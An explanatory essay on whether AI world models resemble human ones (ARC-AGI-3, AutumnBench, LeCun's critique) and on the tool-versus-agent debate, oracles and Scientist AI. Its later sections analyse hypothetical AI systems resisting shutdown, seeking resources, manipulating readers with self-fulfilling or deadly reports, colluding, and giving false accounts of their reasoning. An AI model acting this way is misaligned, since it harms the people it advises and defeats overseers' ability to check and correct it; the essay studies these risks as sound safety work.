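A video can look right even when its physics is wrong. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simple shapes that moved according to exact laws. The generators were almost perfect on situations like those in training but failed on speeds and sizes outside that range. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, judging similarity by colour first and shape last. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator given a blue ball turned it into a square.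 These generators were much smaller than Genie, so Genie may do better, but smooth and realistic video would not be enough to prove that it does.

### LeCun's case against learning from text

LeCun has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and one of his arguments is about quantity. In a 2024 interview, he estimated that a large language model trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person more than 100,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he put the flow of data through the optic nerves at 20 megabytes per second. That comes to

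16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

or some fifty times as much. On this view, most human knowledge of the world comes from watching and handling things, and hardly anybody writes it down because everybody already has it.

He also argues that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, a 100-token answer would be right 37% of the time. Zidan, Pan and colleagues repeat much of this case in *World Models* (2026). They hold that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world and a lasting representation of its state, and that these models struggle with causal reasoning and long plans.

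The argument about errors has held up worst. Under the formula, a model never finds or fixes its mistakes, but current models routinely do both. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced a working operating system, starting from an empty folder. This would be impossible at LeCun's error rates. The copies could test and review each other's code, so most errors didn't have to ruin the project.

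A robotics test of Fable 5.2 is also relevant to the claim about the physical world. According to Hindustan Times, the model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot. The previous version had scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2 did better than most systems built specifically to control robots, and it had no explicit training for some of the tasks. A simulated robot is still easier to control than a real one, because real joints wear out and real objects slip.

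The argument about quantity is harder to assess. Bytes are a poor measure of information about the world, since two successive glances at the same room contain almost the same data, and people who are blind from birth learn a great deal about the world without visual data. But Fable 5.2 can't be used to refute LeCun's narrower claim that *text alone* is not enough, because developers now also train their models on images and the results of actions. The prediction that systems built around a language model would be unable to plan at length or control a body has failed.

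### Tests that people and machines both take

A fair comparison of machines and people should test both in a world that is new to them. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, AutumnBench, which has 43 small grid worlds. A player explores a world for as long as they like, with no goal or score, and can reset it at any time. The player is then tested on one of three tasks: filling in a hidden part of a scene, noticing when the rules have changed, or planning how to reach a target arrangement.

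The AutumnBench paper gives the example of a cook who knows a kitchen well and can estimate when the food in a covered pot will be done, notice that somebody has moved the knives, and plan a meal. A machine that had learned only one recipe might pass the planning test but fail the other two. Because AutumnBench tests all three kinds of ability, it comes closer than most tests to separating a world model from skill at a particular task.

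In the study, 517 people did substantially better than five leading models of the time. The researchers attributed the gap to how the models explored and updated their beliefs. The result is out of date as a measure of current models. Systems of that generation also did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3, another test of exploration, but AI systems have since overtaken most people on it.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move and sometimes click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely only on basic ideas such as objects that persist, simple geometry, gravity and things that pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels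 combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

People solved every game, although that doesn't mean each person solved them all. The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula used at the launch in March 2026. For each level, the score was

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1, where the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needed twice as many actions as that person scored 25% for the level, and one that needed ten times as many scored 1%. A low score could therefore mean that a model had solved a level slowly. All the leading models scored below 1% at launch.

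By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* puts the average saving at 51.7%. The December results, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports them, are:

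| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups are different scaffolds, or *harnesses*. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets too long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for the higher score. But people remember what they were just thinking, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with them fairer. It also contains no information about the games. By contrast, people write some harnesses for a particular game, and a high score with one of these may not carry over to other games. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored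 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The adapter's effect suggests that the tested world model belongs to the network and its memory together. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. The model evidently works out how a game behaves while playing it, and loses much of that work if the software discards its reasoning. A probe of the network before the game would therefore not find the world model.

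ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game state and plan its moves. In one game it noted the level, the orientation of a central hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepted this as a genuine symbolic world model. He wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question is how robust the ability is.

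It may be less general than the scores suggest. Developers have known the format of the games since March, and could train their models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. In a Witness game with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move, but when a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. That was two model generations ago, so Astra and Fable 5.2 may not share the weakness. The ARC games are also closed worlds where the same action in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

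The count of actions also leaves out thinking. A model may reason at length between moves, and Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. The score shows that Astra learns a new game from fewer observations than most people need, and people used to regard learning from few observations as a human speciality.

IntPhys 2, a test of everyday physics that Meta released in 2025, shows realistic computer-generated videos in which, for example, an object passes behind a screen and either reappears or vanishes. The viewer has to judge whether the events are possible. People were nearly always right, while most models of the time did little better than guessing. These included systems trained on a lot of video, which was evidently not enough to teach them everyday physics. The models tested are too old to be a good guide to current ones, and Fable 5.2's results with the simulated robot suggest that the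 gap between models and people has narrowed.

### How good the human model is

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Brenden Lake and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual description of the human standard. It compares people with a network that had learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. The network had played each game for about 924 hours, against two hours for a professional player, and was still poor at Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. People who know Frostbite can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by as little as possible, without learning the game again.

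Human models of the world are often wrong. For example, many Americans think San Diego is west of Reno, when it is actually east. They seem to remember that California is west of Nevada and infer the cities' positions from that. People store places in a rough hierarchy, which takes little memory and usually gives the right answer.

Physics is similar. Michael McCloskey and colleagues (1980) asked university students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube. The ball goes straight, but many students drew it continuing to curve. Over half made striking errors of this kind on such problems, including many who had taken physics courses. In later experiments, people did better when they watched animations of the possible paths and picked the one that looked natural. So someone who draws the wrong path can still recognize the right one when watching it.

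People don't have a single coherent model of the world, though some critics demand one from neural networks. A machine that contradicts itself about the physical world is therefore not necessarily less humanlike, and a perfect map of every city would not make its model more like a person's.

### Content, format and use

A machine could have a human-like world model in three senses. It could represent the same facts as a person, encode them in the same way, or do the same things with them. The evidence for each is quite different.

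The evidence that language models' world models have similar content to people's is good but patchy. Language models contain the locations of cities and the relation between cities and states, and they can predict the results of many everyday actions. They also contain more facts than any one person knows. But a large part of a person's model is about what other people believe, which puzzle games and simulated robots hardly test. Nobody has shown that a machine's model covers everything a four-year-old knows about a kitchen, though examples of what is missing are getting harder to find.

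There is little reason to believe that models and people share a *format*. Lindsey and his co-authors looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When they asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. Astra's shorthand may look more like a person's notes, but to know how much Astra relied on it, researchers would have to change an entry and see whether Astra's moves changed.

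The evidence is now strongest for similar *use*, at least in closed worlds. Astra explores a new game, works out the rules, finds a goal and plans, using fewer actions than most people. This covers much of what Lake and his co-authors wanted. Repeating their Frostbite challenge directly, with a sudden change of goal, would test the rest. People still seem to need much less preparation, but the comparison is awkward because a person's brain has the benefit of evolution and years of childhood.

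A model need not be human-like to be useful for most purposes. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without being told the rules. Zidan and colleagues note that its model predicts only what matters for planning: the reward, the likely outcome and the promising moves. Its design does not require it to represent the positions of the pieces in a form that a player would recognise. A system that plans among people also has to predict what they believe and want, but it might reach the right predictions in an unfamiliar way.

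Format matters to anyone who wants to check a plan before a machine carries it out. The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup passes on notes that a person can at least try to read, but the adapter that raised Gemini's score from 49.8% to 97.5% also preserves reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read.

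## The argument over tool AI and agent AI

A *tool AI* computes and reports plans but leaves people to act on them. The main idea is that people can check a plan before anyone carries it out. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, replied, and much of the later debate builds on their exchange.

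### Two programs with the same first step

Karnofsky compared two programs, a tool and an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays the best action, its likely intermediate effects, and other actions that score well, while the agent executes the best action. His example of a tool is a route planner. Its calculations don't depend on whether the driver takes the suggested route, so it has no reason to trick her into taking it.

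If programmers can separate a program's calculation from what it does with the result, they can choose to write a tool or an agent. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all software. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top answers with a score for each. He therefore thought people should picture general AI as a tool by default. He also suspected, though not confidently, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any.

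This helps safety because people can read a plan and reject it before anyone acts on it. They can also see what a given choice of P would lead to before letting any machine pursue it. Karnofsky expected the objection that a tool has to collect data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool can take its data as given and list "run this experiment" among its suggestions.

He distinguished his tool from an *oracle*, which he took to be an agent that people confine and question. A confined agent might lie to get out, whereas a tool has no goal that lying could serve.

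### Four missing parts

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, accepted that a tool AI might turn out to be the best design, but denied that it was simple or obviously safe. Karnofsky had sketched the program in a few lines of pseudocode. Yudkowsky pointed to four parts that Karnofsky had named but not explained: working out what the user wants, predicting the results of actions, searching for a good plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

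The sketch searched by looping through every possible action, which no real planner can do. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where a computer can follow any sequence of moves exactly, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs 20 moves and another 15 to show that 20 are always enough. A planner working on harder problems will return a good plan that its search happened to find, not necessarily the best one. The plan therefore depends on the search as well as on P, and checking P carefully leaves the search unchecked.

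Plans are hard to explain because the true reason for a plan may be too long to read. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky also imagined a machine that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when nobody can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Biologists could now check this particular claim with software that predicts folding very well, but they would be relying on a second machine.

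A shorter explanation has to leave things out, so the program needs a standard for what matters. Suppose a plan frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A report listing every altered file would be useless, and one mentioning only the freed storage would be worse. To single out the music, the program needs information about what people value. A tool therefore needs much of the same information about human values as a safe agent does.

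Karnofsky answered in the comments by proposing a procedure. People would print the plan, question the program about the plan's effects, change P if the plan looked destructive, and carry out a good plan by other means. They would automate more only after many good plans. He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't think as he does, yet its display lets him understand its predictions. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The program blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a given film.

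Evidence from later language models supports both sides. The models describe their plans in fluent English, as Karnofsky hoped, but these descriptions can be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, gave a false account of how it had added two numbers.

### A report that does harm

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader in which a machine only answers a patient's question, and the answer leads to her death. She asks for the cheapest way to get rid of her disease. The machine predicts that if it tells her she will die soon and nothing can help, she will despair and end her life, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

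An example with invented numbers shows why a machine might choose this answer. Suppose the disease never clears up untreated and a drug cures 80% of the people who take it.

| Report | What patients do | Disease gone, among all who read the report | Disease gone, among those who follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest account of the drug | Half take it | 40% | 80% |
| Same advice with exaggerated warnings | 90% take it | 72% | 80% |
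| "You will die soon whatever you do" | They end their lives | 100% | No advice to follow |

If the machine scores reports by what happens after people read them, the deadly report gets the highest score. The machine just displayed text, and only the patient acted. The prediction also came true, so an audit of the machine's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

"The disease is gone" is a bad criterion because a patient's death satisfies it. A separate fault is that the machine chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's tool isn't supposed to do that, since it scores actions and then reports the scores by a fixed procedure. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could explain a complicated plan, because people seem to choose their words partly by predicting how listeners will take them.

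In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes removing the second fault by optimising advice for what happens *if the client follows it*, as in the last column of the table. The adviser then gains nothing by exaggerating its warnings, because the drug works equally well however many people take it. It might still suggest death as the easiest way to get rid of a disease, but it would gain nothing by disguising the suggestion, and the patient would refuse. Inspecting the adviser's report is a good safeguard against a bad criterion, as long as the report is honest. Drexler admits that competition may favour manipulative advisers anyway, just as it favours news stories that attract attention over true ones.

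Plans with many steps are harder to inspect. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, pointed out that a disastrous plan from a very capable machine would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. The disaster would not be stated in the plan, and people would have to trust the machine's summary of where the steps led. They could still stop halfway if things went badly, which Armstrong counted as a real advantage over an agent. But he thought the machine would then favour plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late, and he concluded that a tool was only slightly safer. The machine would favour such plans if its ranking took people's reactions into account. If the ranking assumes that people will follow each plan to the end, being hard to stop does not improve a plan's rank.

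### Gwern's case for agents

Even a safe tool might lose out to agents. Yudkowsky had noted that most software acts without human approval. For example, a computer reallocates its memory automatically, and factory robots move without first suggesting the movements to a person. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, developed this into a general argument with economic and technical parts.

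The economic half starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up part of a process. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, then improving everything else can speed up the process by a factor of at most

1 / h

If a trading firm's staff account for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed. The staff's share of the delay also grows as the software improves. Suppose a program takes 90 seconds to produce a recommendation and a person takes 10 seconds to approve it. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, the person's share of the delay rises from 10% to 92%.

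People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Drivers who always follow a navigation app similarly lose the skill to notice when it is wrong. Users also mostly want results; for example, someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving.

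In the technical half, Gwern claims that agents will also be more intelligent, because learning involves choices. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a seal starts to leak. A learner that receives test results at random temperatures needs about a thousand of them, while one that chooses each temperature can halve the range every time and needs ten. Gwern finds similar gains from letting a system choose which parts of an input to process, how long to compute, what to look up, which examples to train on and even how to design its successor.

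DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Self-play took it into positions that human games never reach. A network trained only on sensible moves can respond badly to foolish ones, just as the taxi networks trained on shortest routes responded badly to forced detours.

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent can do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can choose to do nothing but answer questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance, and a system that could act but has learned not to is less safe than one that has no means of acting.

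His list of choices also uses the word "agent" very broadly. Most language models choose which parts of a text to process, and a route planner chooses which streets to examine first, but these choices don't give them aims in the world. The examples that bear on safety are those in which a system affects something outside itself to get information or reward. For example, YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that learned by reinforcement, and this was its largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The work's lead author said the new system could lead users "toward a different state". It only displayed suggestions, but training rewarded its effect on users, as in the example of the patient.

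### Services and forklifts

Drexler disputes the assumption that generality requires a single general agent. He imagines *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a limited task. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection can grow to cover everything a general agent could do. Curing cancer, for example, would involve separate systems for modelling cells, running experiments, managing projects and reviewing proposals, with doctors and regulators overseeing them.

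His main example is translation. A perfect translator would need to know about chemistry, history, sport and human motives. But its task ends once it has translated the passage, so it gains nothing from making plans for next year. Training it harder would tend to remove such plans, because they waste computation. Broad knowledge, and even a very good world model, therefore don't require broad aims.

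Drexler also proposes that when people can't read a plan, other systems with different training and information could compete to find its faults. He argues that these systems would struggle to collude, particularly if there were many of them and a single honest critic could expose the rest. This helps most where critics can support their objections with evidence people can follow.

He thinks people could use services to build dangerous agents, and he expects somebody to do so unless others prevent it. Several connected services might also behave like an agent even if nobody designed them to. He sees no sharp boundary between agents and other systems.

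Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, uses an analogy to separate intelligence from agency. He can't lift as much as a champion weightlifter, but with a forklift he can lift more. The forklift supplies the strength and he decides where the load goes. Barak thinks a language model can supply intelligence in the same way to its user, whether a person or another AI system.

Barak agrees with Gwern that people will build agents and that agents will be useful, but disagrees about where their intelligence comes from. A network can learn from every token of existing text, whereas an agent has to act and wait for a reward, so trillions of training steps are practical only with the first method. He estimated that training to predict the next token took 99.9% of the computing power used to build models like GPT-3.5, and that a small amount of further training turned the predictor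 into a chatbot.

That figure is from 2023, and developers now use much more reinforcement learning. The share of computing power is also a poor guide to what a system will do. Even a small amount of training could matter a great deal, just as a driver adds almost nothing to a forklift's strength but controls where it goes. Barak concludes, more modestly, that if many agents can use the same forklift, a world of competing agents becomes more likely than one dominated by a single agent. He adds that this world might not be any safer.

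### Goals that serve other goals

People fear agents largely because of *instrumental goals*, which are useful for almost any aim. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to acquire resources, since more computers would help it play better. Karnofsky objected that Omohundro had assumed that an AI would be an agent by defining it as a system with "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world".

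Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, listed five such goals in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. He combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant system could have no goal except making paperclips. It could do harm without hating anyone because, in Yudkowsky's version, which Bryan Caplan (2016) discusses, people are made of atoms that the system could turn into paperclips. Caplan, an economist sceptical of such fears, agrees that AI systems are not "automatically nice".

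Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that a highly intelligent AI need not seek more resources. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, it can be combined with the goal of translating one sentence. Bostrom's argument that AI would seek resources applies to agents whose goals concern the future, and a system that finishes its task in a second has no use for more resources next year.

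Bostrom's reply to this kind of point was that a tool that searches for solutions to hard problems may also have to plan its own search, including what data to gather and how much computing power to use. A powerful search might then produce a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt the search. The danger depends on whether the search can act while it is running. A program with a fixed amount of computing power and no connection to anything else might output such a plan but couldn't carry it out. By Karnofsky's distinction between calculating and executing, a program that can run code and buy server time while it works is already executing.

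### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alexander Turner and colleagues made part of the argument about instrumental goals precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They consider an agent in a known environment with finitely many states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows the best possible policy for that function. They ask how many reward functions make it best to keep options open.

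A hypothetical office robot can either switch itself off for good or go down a hallway and stay in a kitchen, a mailroom or a workshop. If it maximizes its average reward over a very long time, only the place where it ends up matters. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four endings, and being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or 75%, the best policy is to stay on. With nine rooms, the figure would be 90%.

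The theorem generalises this count to any reward function. If one action's set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of everything another action leads to, plus other outcomes, then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

Turner and his co-authors define the *power* of a state, roughly, as how well an agent can do from that state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot can expect 0.5 when it is off. From the hallway it can choose the best of three rooms, which gives it 0.75 on average. In this sense power is useful for most goals, even though none of them includes power as an aim.

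The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A robot that cares only about the next moment compares the reward for being off with the reward for being in the hallway. Each is higher in half the cases, so the preference for staying on disappears. This supports Drexler's emphasis on short, bounded tasks.

The theorem also counts possible reward functions, but developers don't choose theirs at random. They can give a high reward for stopping when a person asks. Training also doesn't produce perfectly optimal agents, and the agents it produces may not care about the reward at all. Most importantly, the proof assumes an agent with preferences about states of the world. Like Omohundro's argument, it describes what such an agent would tend to do, and doesn't show that a translator or a route planner would become one.

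### Whether a capable system must want something

A critic can therefore reject the starting point and say that a system need not maximise anything. Karnofsky noted that one can fit a *utility function*, a formula that scores outcomes, to any behaviour. We could describe a stone as maximising its time on the ground, but that isn't evidence that anything inside the stone works towards that end. Drexler adds that the idea of a maximiser began as a simplified model of human decision makers, and that intelligent systems need not fit it.

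Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replies that the argument doesn't need a perfect maximiser. To finish a long project, a system has to cope with surprises and return to the same target after each one. A system that switched targets at every obstacle would rarely finish anything. Soares calls this returning behaviour "wanting", without making any claim about feelings. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might say it of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

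He also claims that the target may not be the one the developers intended. His example is evolution, which favoured people who had many surviving children but gave them desires for food, warmth and admiration. People with those desires invented birth control. He adds that a system good at overcoming obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

When Soares wrote, AI systems were poor at long tasks, and he gave large engineering projects as an example of what they couldn't do. Since then, Claude Fable 5.2 has worked for eight days to build an operating system. It must have returned to that target many times, so he seems right to link long tasks with persistence. But returning to a target during a project doesn't show that a system has goals of its own, which would have to last across users and instructions. A builder, for example, may overcome every obstacle to finishing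 a house and still stop when the client cancels the project.

Soares's argument also doesn't determine which part of a system keeps returning to the target. A person could ask a language model for a plan, try it, report what went wrong and ask again. Together they may overcome many obstacles, but the model needs no lasting aim because the person supplies the aim each time. If a software scaffold replaces the person, the whole system can pursue the target unattended. The scaffolded system then wants something in Soares's sense, though the network by itself may not.

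A reviewer of Soares's essay lists other ways to avoid a system that resists its developers. The system could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and put integrity first when the two conflict, as many people do. It could also be persistent in ways that don't include resisting its developers, or people could decline to build systems that pursue long tasks alone. Soares gives no argument that rules these out, though he doubts that developers know how to choose a system's targets reliably.

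### Words, possibilities and predictions

Parts of this debate are only about words. Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a tool. He calls it a "secret agent" with a hidden reward, because Google profits when people use it, drivers send back traffic data, and the suggested routes change that traffic. Karnofsky was describing what the program does with one request, while Gwern includes the company and millions of drivers. They could agree on every fact about Google Maps and still disagree about whether to call it a tool. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a forum post, asks how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal. If both also carry out the same actions, they differ only in name.

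Other disagreements are about what is possible. Nobody in the debate proved whether a machine can explain a complicated plan well without choosing its words for their effect on the reader, or whether limited services can handle projects that take years and keep changing. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that anyone could build a smarter-than-human planner without letting it improve itself, but he didn't call it impossible. Trying to build designs such as Scientist AI, which is meant to predict without acting, may provide better evidence than further argument. A working system would show that the design is possible, although a failure might only reflect a poor design.

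A third question is what people will build, which depends on their incentives. Karnofsky accepted that some might launch agents in a race for power. He thought security measures were needed to stop them, since people that reckless would ignore any theory of safe agents. Drexler expects machines to take over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. But he thinks leaders will keep control of strategy, because they usually have time to think, and a machine that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. US nuclear strategy allows for a very fast response, but people spent decades planning it.

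Gwern expects the pressure to reach further, and cites signs that the human overseers of American military drones are starting to approve decisions without real scrutiny. So far, events have partly matched both forecasts, as developers built general predictors first and then turned them into agents. Even if Drexler is right about strategy, leaders may be choosing from options that a machine generated, using summaries that it also wrote. They would then have real control only if the summaries were honest and the leaders could understand them.

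## Proposals for a system that predicts but does not act

People can trust a machine's report more easily if the machine gains nothing from how they react to it. Some proposed designs reward a system for accurate answers in a way that gives it no incentive to influence people. Others train a system so that it never acquires goals. Under one interpretation of language models, a network trained only to predict text already has no goals.

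### Oracles that nobody reads

Karnofsky contrasted his tool with an *oracle*, an agent confined to answering questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is an arbitrarily intelligent agent, it gets its highest reward for escaping, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. A secure box doesn't help because the oracle can still give that answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke change what earns the reward.

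An oracle may have a reason to manipulate people even if it can't escape. Suppose a newspaper asks one how likely a bank is to fail this month. The chance is 5% if depositors stay calm. If they read a forecast above 50%, they rush to withdraw their savings, and the chance rises to 99%. The oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, where failure counts as 1 and survival as 0.

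| Forecast | Average penalty if depositors read it | Average penalty if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.93 |

Both forecasts would be accurate once published. But announcing the bank run would cause it, and the oracle gets a lower penalty for that forecast because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. The oracle can therefore ruin the bank without having any aim that concerns banks.

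Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* removes this incentive. On a small, random share of occasions, which they call *erasures*, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. On all other occasions the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 for an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer, and S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning one that gives the best average score for an honest estimate. The squared penalty, with a minus sign, is such a rule. Only the last column of the table now counts, so the oracle should answer 5%. If erasures are one occasion in a hundred, all the average penalties shrink a hundredfold, but 5% is still the best answer. An answer that talked people into releasing the oracle would earn nothing either, because they read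 only answers that have already received zero.

The drawback is that the oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict the profits companies would make if no forecast were published. If it correctly predicted a profit of 6 for one company, publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast for that company would have had to be 10.5 to be accurate.

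Scoring an oracle only on erased answers, which nobody reads, is also an advantage when the answer is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want a warning to help them prevent the danger it predicts. For example, if they read that a dam will burst, they repair it. An oracle scored on published answers would lose points for that warning because the dam did not burst. In *counterfactual planning*, a related approach, a system plans in an imagined world that differs from the real one, and the erasures can be confined to that world.

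The questions must also have answers that a machine can score. People can ask whether a medical treatment works only if they are willing to test it even when the oracle's answer is erased before they see it. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might then predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only when its answers are erased, so it learns slowly if erasures are rare.

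Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This lets people ask it questions with no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund. They could fund its choice and a random one, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. But splitting a long answer between two such oracles and scoring them only at the end would be unsafe, because each could supply half of a dangerous message. The short list also wouldn't protect the bank, since "it will fail" is a short answer.

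Both oracles are still agents, each with a goal that ends when it receives a score. The safety argument assumes that training produces a system that pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote down. If training instead produced a system with a goal involving the bank itself, hiding a few of its answers would not make it honest in the others.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern deep learning, wants to prevent such an aim from forming. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goal-directedness, and argue that people can lose control only of a system with all three. Their proposed *Scientist AI* would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by outputting probabilities.

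The design has two components. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data, written as statements linked by cause and effect. The inference machine answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more credible theories more weight. The two are separate because describing a world can be much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Once the system has good theories, it can use them to generate as many practice examples as its computers allow.

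A theory's weight is proportional to

2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

so each additional bit halves the weight, and a theory gains weight by making the data less surprising. Suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant asks to flush a pipe with solvent, and there are two theories about the residue in the pipe. (The numbers are invented, and real theories would be far longer.)

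| | Residue is harmless | Residue reacts with the solvent |
|---|---|---|
| Length of theory | 20 bits | 22 bits |
| Probability of the plant's records | 1% | 2% |
| Weight | 67% | 33% |
| Chance of injury if the agent flushes the pipe | 0.1% | 30% |

A system that relied on the single best theory would report a 0.1% risk, whereas the weighted average is about 10%. Used as a *guardrail*, Scientist AI would compare the average with a limit set by people, say 1%, and block the action because the estimate exceeds it. It would likewise consider several plausible interpretations of a vague safety rule such as "do no harm" instead of committing to the most convenient one.

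Scientist AI would also learn from text differently from a language model. If someone writes on a website that a solvent is safe, the system records that they wrote it, and treats the solvent's actual safety as a hidden fact that may help explain why. The writer might instead have been mistaken or trying to sell the solvent. When asked about the solvent, a language model predicts what a person would write, whereas Scientist AI should estimate whether the claim is true.

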